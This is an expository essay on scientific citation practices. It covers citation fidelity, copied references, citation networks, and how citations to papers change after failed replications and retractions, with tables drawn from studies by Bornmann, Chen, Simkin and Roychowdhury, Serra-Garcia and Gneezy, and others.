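A book usually contains more ideas than a chemistry paper, so it is harder to tell which idea a citation refers to. To find out, Bornmann and colleagues listed the main concepts in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and in two of Karl Popper's books, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* and *Conjectures and Refutations*. They chose search words for each concept and counted how often those words appeared in the citing passages. The table shows the share of concept-related citations that mention each concept.

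| Author and concept | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn: paradigm | 2,294 | 82.1% |
| Kuhn: scientific revolution | 359 | 12.8% |
| Kuhn: normal science | 254 | 9.1% |
| Kuhn: structure | 160 | 5.7% |
| Kuhn: anomaly | 113 | 4.0% |
| Kuhn: incommensurability | 99 | 3.5% |
| Kuhn: crisis | 59 | 2.1% |
| Popper: falsification | 621 | 92.0% |
| Popper: induction | 40 | 5.9% |
| Popper: corroboration | 25 | 3.7% |
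| Popper: demarcation | 21 | 3.1% |

Kuhn's book seems to stand for the concept of "paradigm" in nearly every discipline. The share of passages citing it that mention the concept hardly changed, from 82.1% before 2000 to 83.0% after 2010. Popper's books became more closely tied to falsification, with the share mentioning it rising from 85% to 95%. The shares for different concepts add up to more than 100% because some passages mention several.

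These percentages leave out every passage that contained none of the search words. Bornmann and colleagues found 38,474 papers citing Kuhn and had the citing passages for 4,710 of them, but only 2,441 of those used any of the Kuhn concepts they searched for. The word "paradigm" therefore appeared in roughly two-fifths of the papers they could search. For Popper, fewer than a third of the searchable papers contained any of the search terms. Authors who used none of the terms may have been citing these books for a general view of science, or for nothing in particular.

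A word search can't distinguish an author who accepts Kuhn's theory from one who rejects it or has only borrowed the word. Bornmann and colleagues looked for expressions of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "might", and found them in about 14% of the mentions of Kuhn's concepts and 12% of Popper's. But an author can disagree without hedging. The researchers also tried to measure whether the passages were favourable, but left out the results because they were not promising.

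Kuhn remarked on scientists who remember their heroes' names but not their writings. The same may be true of people who cite his own book, because an author who announces a new paradigm in marketing can use the word "paradigm" without needing Kuhn's theory.

### How closely the sentence matches the source

Citation fidelity is how accurately an author reports the claims of a cited work. Researchers have usually measured it by reading both the citing and the cited text. In 2024, Cory Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals this way and found that about 19% omitted a crucial nuance or misrepresented the earlier research. This is slow and requires expertise, so it is hard to do for whole fields.

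Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) automated the comparison in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*. They searched about 42 million full-text English-language papers for sentences that ended with a reference to a single source, and used a classifier to select those that gave background information. They used another classifier to find the sentences in the cited papers that stated results or conclusions, which were about 30% of the text.

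A language model trained on human ratings then compared the citing sentence with these results and conclusions. It scored each pair of sentences from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (the same information). Authors usually cite a whole paper rather than a particular sentence, so Chen and colleagues kept only the score of the best match. This favors high scores, since the author may have meant a different sentence. They obtained about 13 million pairs, with most scores around 3.5.

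One of their examples of high fidelity shows a weakness in the measure. The cited paper reported that playing music and talking to a fetus was associated with fewer autistic-like behaviours later. The citing author wrote that doing so "might prevent" autistic traits. This pair scored 4.147, even though the citing author had turned an association into a possible causal effect.

Chen and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how fidelity varies with each characteristic of a citation, holding the others constant. The table shows some of their coefficients converted into differences on the five-point scale.

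| Difference between two citations | Difference in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Cited paper is 40 years older | −0.28 |
| Cited paper has 10,000 more citations | −0.04 |
| Cited paper is freely available | +0.02 |
| Both papers belong to the same field | +0.03 |
| The papers share an author | +0.02 |
| Citing paper is in biology, not physics | +0.25 |

By these estimates, the age of Langer's paper would lower the fidelity of its citations much more than its fame would. Chen and colleagues suggest that authors read older works less thoroughly and may rely on other people's accounts of canonical ones. Scores may also fall because a field's vocabulary changes, so an accurate modern summary looks less like the original. Authors presumably know what their own papers say, yet their citations of those papers scored only 0.02 higher, so differences in wording may account for much of the variation in scores.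 All the characteristics together explain only about 5% of that variation.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether claims degrade as authors pass them on. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in the same original work. The papers in each pair came from the same year and field, but one also cited an intermediary, a paper that had itself cited the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 lower in the papers that cited an intermediary, a small difference about as large as the effect of eight or nine years of age. When the intermediary's account was less faithful, the account in the paper that cited it tended to be less faithful too.

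We would expect this second result if authors took their account of the original from the intermediary. But citing the intermediary doesn't prove that they did, and papers matched by year and field still differ in many other ways. An author who cites both works may be describing how later researchers developed the claim, so the wording could be less like the original's without being wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score isn't the same as a miscitation.

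### Copied references

An author can also copy a reference without opening the original. In late 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* looked for evidence of this in misprints. They examined about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper by Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless. The volume, page number or year was wrong in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times.

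Two authors will rarely make the same page-number mistake independently. Some slips are likelier than others, but we would expect even a slip with a 1 in 50 chance to appear only about four times among 196 misprints. Most of the repetitions must therefore come from authors copying the reference from each other.

Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated the proportion of all references that authors copy by treating a misprint as a marker. The 45 original misprints led to 151 repetitions, or about 3.4 each. An author who copies a reference doesn't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should spread at the same rate. If each reference taken from the original leads to 3.4 copies, the share taken from the original is

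R = 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23

This equals the number of distinct misprints divided by the total, 45 ÷ 196. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, extended the calculation to twelve well-known physics papers. Simulations gave estimates between 10% and 49% for individual papers. When they assumed the same share for all twelve, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the share was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

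The estimate has some known errors. Authors sometimes repeat their own misprints, and correcting for this raises the figure for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced some mistakes, since 16 of 88 references that seemed misprinted were correct in the articles themselves. Neither problem comes close to explaining why one misprint appears 78 times.

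It is harder to infer from a copied reference that the author hadn't read the paper. An author may read a paper carefully and, months later, copy its details from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied in 2002 that copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original. They added that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. By 2011 they conceded that they couldn't rigorously prove that people who copied references hadn't read the papers, but they thought this was the simplest explanation.

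"Read Before You Cite!" counts as a reader anyone who took the reference from the original or from another trusted source, such as a reliable database. So someone who read the cited work years ago and copied the reference from another paper's bibliography is a non-reader, while someone who looked up the reference in a database and never opened the work is a reader. Repeated misprints in citations are good evidence about where authors get their bibliographic details, but much weaker evidence about what they have read.

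Copied quotations are better evidence because they involve the text itself. Jonathan and Stephen Cole quoted a passage from a book by José Ortega y Gasset, introducing three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke later found seven papers that cited the Coles and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. These six authors probably took the quotation from the Coles, but seven papers are too few to estimate how common this is.

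Copying can also produce cumulative advantage, because authors have more chances to copy a reference that already appears in many lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled a scientist who picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. In this model, about 44 of 18,500 papers would receive more than 500 citations, and in the physics journal they studied, 44 papers had received at least 500. They chose the values of five papers and 14% to fit the data, so the match shows only that copying could produce such an unequal distribution.

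Even if everyone read what they cited, reading would do little to expose a false finding. For example, researchers needed new experiments to show that choosing a ticket doesn't make people feel luckier. They could not have learned this by rereading Langer's paper.

### Following one claim through a literature

Papers that cite each other can make a claim look much better supported than it is. Steven Greenberg showed this in 2009 with a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Patients' muscles were believed to produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and to be injured by it. Greenberg searched the medical literature for statements about this belief and mapped their citations. According to Bornmann and colleagues, the network contained 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief.

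A citation path runs from a paper to one it cites, then to one that paper cites, and so on. A few hundred citations can form an enormous number of paths, because the routes multiply wherever a paper cites several others. For example, if there are eleven generations of two papers each, and each paper after the first generation cites both papers in the previous one, then 22 papers and 40 citations form 2,048 paths from the newest generation to the oldest. If only the two oldest papers contain data, all of those paths lead to the same two studies.

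Greenberg identified three ways in which the belief gained unfounded authority:

- Citation bias: authors neglected papers that refuted or weakened the belief.
- Amplification: papers without any data on the question repeated the belief and so added to its apparent support.
- Invention: authors changed the claim while citing it, for instance by presenting a hypothesis as a fact.

Invention is a failure of citation fidelity, and we can detect it by comparing a sentence with its source. A literature can have citation bias even when every sentence in it is accurate, so detecting bias also requires looking for the papers that authors left out. Greenberg's findings show that the number of supporting citations was a poor guide to the evidence for the belief, but not that the belief was false.

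We can't tell from one network how common these problems are, and Greenberg may have chosen an unusually bad one. Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere, though they may also have picked subjects that looked suspicious. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. In the resulting network of 72 studies, an article that questioned whether the operation worked had only two citations.

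*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from the chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. Authors might have cited the papers reporting harm more because they were better studies, so the difference isn't necessarily bias. But papers were also consistently more likely to be cited when their authors had more authority or their journals had more prestige.

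The chain of citations behind a claim may also contain no evidence. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies network analysis to widely repeated figures about irrigation, food and water. The network for the water figures contains 2,926 documents. Some chains end in a document that gives the figure without a source, and others in a document that doesn't contain the figure.

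### When loose citation misleads the reader

Citing an old text unfaithfully may sometimes be good. In *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology*, the philosopher Knobe (2025) observes that philosophers expect each other to read an old paper carefully and report it accurately, while psychologists often cite an old work without having read it. He wonders how many of those who cite Gordon Allport's 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice* have read a single page. Knobe thinks the psychologists' practice has some merit, even though the philosophers' practice looks obviously better.

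His best example comes from mathematics. A calculus lecturer who teaches the Riemann integral doesn't have to present it as Bernhard Riemann did, and it would be absurd to object by quoting Riemann's original texts. Later mathematicians often understood an idea better than the person who introduced it, so students are better off learning the improved version.

Knobe suggests that psychologists do something similar, though he admits he is caricaturing them a little. They work out what is true, write a sentence that states it, and then cite earlier papers that either defend the statement or helped lead to it. He has seen his own papers cited this way after later research showed that he hadn't got things quite right. He says he doesn't know which practice is better.

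We can test his defence by asking whether a loose citation misleads the reader about the evidence. The name "Riemann integral" clearly doesn't, because the evidence for a theorem is its proof, which the lecturer can present in full, and Riemann's name is only a label. In psychology the evidence is in the experiments, and readers use citations to find them. If an author cites an old paper along with the newer experiments that built on it, readers may get the history slightly wrong but can still find the evidence. If the old paper is the only reference, they will reasonably assume that it contains data supporting the sentence. *Micropublications*, an article on representing scientific arguments, treats a citation as a summary of the evidence behind a claim, so a summary that distorts the evidence puts the support for the claim in doubt.

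The 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick on opioid addiction clearly fails this test. Porter and Jick reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. Chen and colleagues recount that authors later cited the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Like Knobe's psychologists, the citing authors had changed an old claim, but later research had not shown that their broader version was an improvement.

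Knobe's defence therefore depends on the first step, in which authors work out what is true from evidence beyond the old paper. Authors who copy a sentence along with its reference skip that step. A claim may differ from its source because researchers improved it or because authors distorted it, and neither a citation count nor a fidelity score shows which happened. This is another reason to check the original wording of canonical texts, including the well-known ones on machine intelligence.

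A faithful citation can mislead readers too. An author who writes that choosing a lottery ticket makes people more confident of winning, and cites only Langer, has reported her conclusion accurately, but readers who look up the paper won't learn about the 2021 experiments. If the author writes instead that many gamblers overrate their control over chance, the sentence is closer to what researchers now believe but less faithful to Langer. In both cases, the author could avoid misleading readers by also citing the newer research.

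## What happens to citations when a finding is contradicted or retracted

Most authors who cite a finding after a failed replication don't mention the failure. Several teams have counted such citations and studied whether a failed replication makes people cite the original paper less. Their results look contradictory unless we separate two questions: whether unreliable findings get more citations to begin with, and whether citations fall after a failed replication. Unreliable papers could be cited unusually often and still lose citations after a failure.

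### Separating a gap from a change

The invented figures below are average citations per year for two groups of papers, before and after other researchers tried to replicate them.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that failed | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Papers that replicated | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| Gap | 16 | 13 | −3 |

If we had only the "after" column, we would see failed papers getting 13 more citations a year than sound ones, and might conclude that failing does no harm. If we looked only at the failed papers, we would put the harm at 2 citations. But citations to the other papers rose over the same period, so the failed papers would probably have gained some too. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one group's change from the other's:

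(28 − 30) − (15 − 14) = −3

On these figures, a failure lowers a paper's yearly citations by 3, and the earlier gap of 16 does not affect the estimate.

The method assumes that citations to both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had published any replications. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. The result also depends on whether the change is measured as a number or a percentage. If every paper lost 10% of its citations through age alone, the papers that failed to replicate would drop from 30 to 27 and the others from 14 to 12.6. Subtracting one change from the other would give −1.6, even though the failed replications had no effect. In the table, citations to the failed papers fell to 93% of their earlier level while citations to the others rose to 107%, a relative fall of about 13%.

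A successful replication may also increase a paper's citations, in which case the −3 would reflect both the citations lost after a failed replication and those gained after a successful one.

### Whether failed papers were more popular all along

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on popularity. It used three large projects that had repeated published experiments: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. The projects drew on all the experimental papers in certain journals and years, rather than on papers that looked suspicious. A replication counted as successful if it found an effect in the original direction that was statistically significant, meaning that the result would be unlikely if there were no effect.

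By the end of 2019, papers that failed this test averaged 153 more citations than papers that passed, or about 16 more a year. The gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Within psychology, it was small and not significant. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, had also found that success in the psychology project did not predict a paper's citations.

The press release for the 2021 article described the failed papers as cited "153 times more", but 153 is the number of additional citations, not a multiple. If the two groups were the same size and averaged 438 citations overall, as a somewhat larger version of the same data did, the failed papers would average about 514 citations and the others 361, a ratio of 1.4. Times Higher Education mistakenly reported that failed papers in *Nature* and *Science* got 38 to 44 more citations a year. Those numbers are the journals' impact factors, the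 average yearly citations to their recent papers, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had given to show that a gap of 16 is substantial.

Before the replications, experts bet on which experiments would succeed, and the papers they doubted had more citations. So experts could often recognize a doubtful result, yet these papers had passed peer review. To explain why weaker findings attract more citations, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they say they cannot test this. The pattern could also appear without lenient reviewers. A surprising result is more likely than a dull one to be a fluke and to be talked about, so reviewers who applied the same standard to every paper would still let through some flukes that attract attention.

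Some of the later citations might have been there to point out the failed replication, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at about 2,500 papers that cited studies after they had failed to replicate. About 83% of the papers were accessible, were in English and cited the study in the text. Only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure, even though mentioning "mixed" evidence counted. The share was 15% for *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

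Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenged Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding. Raff objected to their statistical model, Poisson regression, because it assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In the data, the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used robust standard errors, which don't depend on that assumption. Raff also objected to pooling fields with different citation rates, although the original model already gave each replication project its own baseline.

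His reruns are harder to dismiss. He tried six combinations of model and data, and failed papers weren't cited more in any of them. However, he was working with 139 studies and couldn't work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had got down to 80. His 139 are probably all 100 psychology replications plus the 18 and the 21, whereas they kept only the 41 psychology studies on which experts had placed bets. Adding 59 papers from the field with the smallest gap should shrink the average gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar results with 96 of the psychology studies, so the sample probably isn't the whole explanation, but a finding this sensitive to the choice of model and papers is not very secure.

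Raff then modeled citations per year instead of total citations, estimating a separate effect for each field. Raff found no relationship between replication and citation in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine, papers that replicated got more citations.

Raff found the same positive relationship between reproducibility and citations in machine learning, using a separate set of papers he had documented in 2019. A paper counted as reproducible if an independent team could repeat its experiments and get similar results. Papers with released code also got more citations. This makes sense if people cite machine learning papers mainly for their methods, as biologists do with the 1976 protein paper. But many of the papers interested him personally, and the relationship may run the other way, because a popular method comes with more tutorials and discussion, which make it easier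 to reproduce.

Failed papers published in some prestigious journals, particularly *Nature* and *Science*, may therefore have been cited more than sound ones from the start, but there is no good evidence that this holds across science. Only in medicine and machine learning is there any sign that sound papers are cited more.

### What a failed replication shows

All of these comparisons sort papers by whether a replication was significant, not by whether the claim is true. Suppose two replications both estimate an effect of 0.20. One has a standard error of 0.08 and passes the usual significance test. The other has a smaller sample and a standard error of 0.105, so it just misses and counts as a failure, even though its estimate is the same. The psychology project's organizers had themselves warned against treating its failures as false positives.

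How many papers fail to replicate depends heavily on the test used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction, 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims replicated. Across thirteen measures of success, the rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from combining the new data with the old, so the original positive result counts toward success. Rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

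The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The replications' median statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was 99.6%, but this was calculated for effects as large as the original ones. If the true effect is less than half that size, a replication can miss it much more often.

We can work out roughly what this implies. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true and *s* the chance that a replication confirms a true claim, and assume that 3% of false claims pass by luck. Then

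0.493 = t × s + (1 − t) × 0.03

If *s* is 0.9, about 53% of the claims are true, and about one in ten failures is a true claim that the replication missed. If *s* is 0.7, about 69% of the claims are true, and about four in ten failures are true claims that the replication missed. These values of *s* are guesses, and a claim counted as true here may have a real effect that is far smaller than reported. Still, the same replication rate can occur with very different shares of true claims.

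A replication may also be badly designed, and researchers usually repeat only one result from a paper with several. In the economics project, they repeated the first result of each study even when it wasn't the main point.

Mislabelling papers also makes differences in citations look smaller than they are. Suppose false claims really get 30 citations a year and true ones 14, but a fifth of the papers in each group belong in the other. The "failed" group would average 26.8 and the "replicated" group 17.2, so we would measure a gap of 9.6 instead of 16. Mislabelling could also hide part of any fall in citations after a claim is shown to be false.

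### Whether a published failure reduces citing

Five studies compare the citations of papers that failed to replicate with those of other papers over the same years. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, and von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, both used the psychology project, whose results came out in 2015. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used all three projects. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, studied economics papers, and Clark, Connor and colleagues (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate.

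| Study | Papers | Years after the replication | Estimated effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schafmeister | 95 in psychology | Under 6 | Little evidence of any |
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Under 7 | 5% to 9% fewer citations, not significant |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 in three projects | About 1 to 4 | 1.2 fewer a year, not significant |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics, before matching | 3, or 5 in a second analysis | Between 0.4 fewer and 1.7 more a year, mostly not significant |
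| Clark, Connor and colleagues | 228 failures in psychology | Up to 14 | 14% fewer on average, growing over time |

Four of the five studies found no clear effect, but three of those four relied wholly or largely on the same psychology project, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A result that isn't significant can also be compatible with a real fall in citations. The estimate of 1.2 fewer citations a year in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data has a standard error of 0.94, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 3 fewer a year to a slight increase.

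The psychology project also reported about 100 replications in a single article, which a researcher looking up one of the originals had no particular reason to come across. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals cited the replication attempt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's higher figure of 12% includes any mention of a failure, from any source. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, von Hippel also blames search engines such as Google Scholar, which rank papers with many past citations first and so put a replication below the study it contradicts. He compares researchers who trust such literature to explorers setting out for the Kong Mountains, a nonexistent range that mapmakers had copied from one another for decades.

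Coupé and Reed used replications published individually in peer-reviewed journals to avoid depending on one project. They excluded original studies with more than one replication. They accepted the replicating authors' conclusions, by which 111 of the 204 original studies had failed to replicate, 41 had been confirmed and 52 had mixed results.

They then looked for papers that nobody had replicated, from the same year and broad field, with nearly the same citation history. In their example, an original received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years, one candidate received 1, 4 and 10, and another received 2, 6 and 7. All three papers total 15 citations, but the yearly differences from the original add up to 4 for the first candidate and 2 for the second, so the second is the better match. They measured the citation lead each original gained over its matches after the replication,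 and compared the leads of originals that failed to replicate with those of the rest.

In the more cautious version of the analysis, papers that researchers tried to replicate gained between 0.5 and 2 citations a year relative to matched papers, perhaps because a replication draws attention to the original. Papers that failed to replicate gained about as much as those that replicated successfully. Coupé and Reed point out that researchers may choose to replicate papers whose popularity is about to grow, so the replications may not have caused the gain. They are more confident about the comparison between failures and successes, because nobody knew the outcome when choosing the paper.

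Obscure papers are much easier to match, which weakens this design. The 204 original papers had a median of 23 citations when the replication appeared, but the median was 6 for those that remained under the strictest matching rule. For a paper cited three times a year, a 14% drop is less than half a citation a year. An effect the size of Clark and Connor's could therefore exist in economics without showing up in Coupé and Reed's estimates.

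Follow-up time may explain much of the difference between the two psychology results. If the loss grew steadily from zero and averaged 14% over 14 years, it would reach about 28% by the end but average only 5% over the first five years, which is the bottom of von Hippel's range. He had fewer than half as many failed replications to study, and may have seen an early stage of the same slow decline. Connor gave a similar account in Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate 'less likely to be cited'*. He thought that news of a failure spreads gradually through a research community, and his team's models predicted that the difference would keep growing.

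Something other than slow-spreading news could also be the cause. Clark and Connor's team compared papers that had failed to replicate with papers that had not, and the two groups may differ in subject as well as reliability. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* mentions anecdotal evidence that research on social priming, the idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour, declined rapidly after many of its findings failed to replicate. If researchers leave a whole topic, every paper on it loses citations, including those nobody has tried to replicate. That would still be a kind of self-correction, but it would also hurt sound papers on the topic.

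A 14% fall in citations does little to help readers tell true claims from false ones. If a true claim and a false one are cited equally often and the false one then loses 14% of its citations, the true claim receives about 1.16 citations for each citation of the false one. That ratio is close to the one in the earlier example, where continued citation was very weak evidence of truth. If the false claim was cited more often to begin with, it may still be cited more often after the fall.

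Psychologists seem to change their opinions more readily than their citations. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, asked research psychologists about various effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds as much as they had predicted, but less than a Bayesian calculation suggested they should if they trusted the results. However, they had been shown the replications, and many researchers who cite the original studies have probably never seen a replication of them.

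Larger studies are under way. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, presented in May 2026) uses FORRT's library of more than 1,000 replications from different fields. It compares papers whose findings failed to replicate with matched papers, and tests whether the effect of a failed replication depends on things like the journal's rank or whether the paper is free to read. The results are preliminary, and the published summary gives no estimate of the effect.

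FORRT's *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer*, an online tool updated every Monday, uses the same library. It aligns original studies by the year of their first replication and estimates how their citations change in the years before and after. The model adjusts for each paper's usual citation level and for general changes in citation from one calendar year to the next. The tool also counts later papers that cite both the original and a replication, which is a more direct sign that authors know about the replication. FORRT's researchers have also designed a trial that notifies authors about replications.

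### Two psychology classics

Most of the papers in these studies were ordinary and only a few years old when researchers replicated them, so we can't assume that citations to a canonical text would change the same way. A famous paper has more readers who might hear of a failed replication, but more textbooks and reference lists also keep directing people to it.

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) included two papers that psychologists had been citing for decades. Roy Baumeister and colleagues claimed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect they called ego depletion. Fritz Strack and colleagues claimed in 1988 that people find cartoons funnier if they hold a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile. By the end of 2019, the 1998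 paper had 1,974 citations in the study's database and the 1988 paper had 708.

In 2016, many laboratories jointly tried to repeat each finding, with more than 2,000 participants each time, compared with 67 and 92 in the original studies. The estimated effect for ego depletion fell from 2.05 standard deviations to 0.04, and the difference in ratings in the pen study fell from 0.82 points to 0.03. Hardwicke and colleagues chose these cases because the new evidence was much stronger than the old, so if replications ever change how people cite a paper, these should have.

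| | Baumeister (1998) | Strack (1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in 2015 | 191 | 56 |
| Citations in 2019 | 199 | 41 |
| Favourable before the replication | 79% | 88% |
| Favourable afterwards | 77% | 78% |
| Citing articles that also cited the replication, 2017 | 20% | 13% |
| Citing articles that also cited the replication, 2019 | 18% | 41% |

Yearly citations to Strack's paper fell by about a quarter, while citations to other articles from the same journal and year kept rising. Authors also became more likely to mention the replication. Even so, nearly four in five of the later citations supported the claim, and only 7% opposed it. Baumeister's paper was hardly affected, with citations rising slightly and the favourable share almost unchanged.

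Researchers had a better excuse for ignoring the ego-depletion result. The laboratories used a computer task adapted from a 2014 study instead of repeating the 1998 experiment, so a defender could say that they had tested something else. Hardwicke and colleagues therefore looked for authors who had made such arguments. Across all their cases, which also included claims that a glimpse of an American flag or of money shifts political attitudes, 60 articles cited the original study favourably while also citing its replication. Of these, 31 gave a reason. Most of the reasons were differences in method or conditions, some were other supporting studies, and two were doubts about the replicators' competence.

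Of the 45 articles that defended an original, only three had one of its authors among their own, and only nine had a past collaborator of a first author. About half reported new data. This looks like a real scientific dispute, and a field that openly disputes a failed replication is doing much better than one that ignores it. But in both cases, most authors who cited the old paper did not mention the replication, as has mostly happened with Langer's paper.

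Two cases are too few to establish what usually happens to a classic, and the results differ so much that an average would mean little. They do show that a strong contradiction isn't always enough to make authors stop citing a famous claim within a few years.

### After a retraction

A journal that retracts a paper declares that readers should no longer rely on it, usually because of fraud or a serious error. Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies that compared retracted biomedical papers with matched papers that had not been retracted. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues estimated in 2012 that retraction reduced yearly citations by 65%, and Pierre Azoulay and colleagues put the figure at 69% in 2015.

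Retractions also reduce citations to other papers. Azoulay and colleagues found that biomedical articles on subjects related to a retracted paper lost 5% to 10% of their citations. Von Hippel estimates that psychology papers lose about the same share when they fail to replicate. A 2013 study found that when researchers had a paper retracted, their earlier work lost 6.9% of its citations a year, but not if they had reported the error themselves.

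Part of the difference must come from how serious the problems are, since a journal retracts a paper only when something has gone badly wrong. A retraction is also easier to spot, because the journal normally attaches the notice to the paper, whereas a replication is a separate article that readers have to find. In 2019 the reference manager Zotero began warning users when a paper in their collection had been retracted. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest similar warnings for replications, though they point out that software can't easily judge whether a study is a relevant replication of a particular claim.

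Even a fall of 65% leaves about a third of the citations. Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, keeps a list of the ten most-cited retracted papers. Several of them have received more citations since their retraction than before it, though some of those later citations may be warnings.

In 2020, Jodi Schneider and colleagues studied citations of one retracted paper, a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with chronic lung disease. The journal *Chest* published it in 2005 and retracted it in 2008 because the data had been falsified. Schneider's team were able to read 112 articles that cited the trial after its retraction, some of them more than a decade later. Only five mentioned the retraction. Of the other 107, 44 described the trial in some detail, so their readers learned about its results without being warned that the data were false.

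## Experiments and surveys on how authors choose references

The authors who left out the omega-3 trial's retraction may not have heard of it, or may have known and not cared, and we can't tell which from their articles. To find out, researchers can ask authors about their references, or run experiments that change what people know about a work without changing the work.

### What authors say about works they have cited

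For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed researchers about works they had cited. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 people who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two references from their paper. About 15% finished the survey, providing data from 9,380 authors on 17,154 references in 15 fields, from oncology to the history and philosophy of science. The sample included works at every level of popularity, and asking about two references let the team compare a famous and an obscure work cited by the same person.

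In one question, respondents rated how much the cited work had influenced their research choices, from "very minor" (their paper would have been much the same without it) to "very major" (it had motivated the entire project). Excluding self-citations, 54% of the references had minor or very minor influence, and only 17.6% had major or very major influence. If authors cite mainly to acknowledge debts, as Kaplan thought, most of those debts are small.

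Authors also rated how well they knew the work. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the article, the average rating was about 3 out of 5, which meant knowing the findings, the methods and some of the limitations. At least a quarter of the ratings were 1 or 2, which did not include knowing any limitations.

These results suggest that authors read what they cite much more often than Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred from copied misprints, but the survey probably overstates how well authors know their references. Its lowest answer was "only familiar with main findings", so someone who had never opened the work had no accurate option, and respondents could skip references they didn't remember.

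Highly cited works were more likely to have had a major influence on the authors citing them. The statistical model put the chance at 6.2% for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. So even a paper with 10,000 citations has no major influence on about four in five of the authors who cite it. Authors also knew highly cited works better, but only by about 0.12 points on the five-point scale for each tenfold increase in citations.

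There were reasons to expect the opposite. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention Susan Leigh Star's complaint that authors who cite her classic paper on "boundary objects" tend to miss key features of the concept. Mizruchi and Fein found that authors cite a famous article on organizations, by DiMaggio and Powell, in ways only loosely connected to what it says. These may be unusual cases. But the survey mainly sampled works published in 2000, 2005 and 2010, which were at most about 15 years old when cited. Chen and colleagues found that citation fidelity falls much more with a work's age than with its fame, so authors may not read a forty-year-old classic as closely as a famous paper from 2005.

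Authors also treated references differently depending on when they found them. They discovered about 58% before the project began or in its early stages, often through colleagues, talks or classes. Works they found while drafting scored about a point lower for both knowledge and influence. At that stage, authors have usually made their main decisions and are looking for support. They tended to find famous works early, which gave those works more chance to affect the research.

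### Showing some authors the citation count

The survey also included an experiment. On a random 15% of the forms, respondents saw how many citations the work had and how it ranked by citations among papers from the same field and year. Respondents then rated the work against others in its field, with 50 meaning a typical paper. The table shows how many points seeing the count changed the ratings for works in the less-cited and more-cited halves of their field.

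| Rating | Less-cited half | More-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Novelty | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| Validity | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Generalizability | −4.9 | −1.1 |
| Significance | −3.6 | +0.4 |

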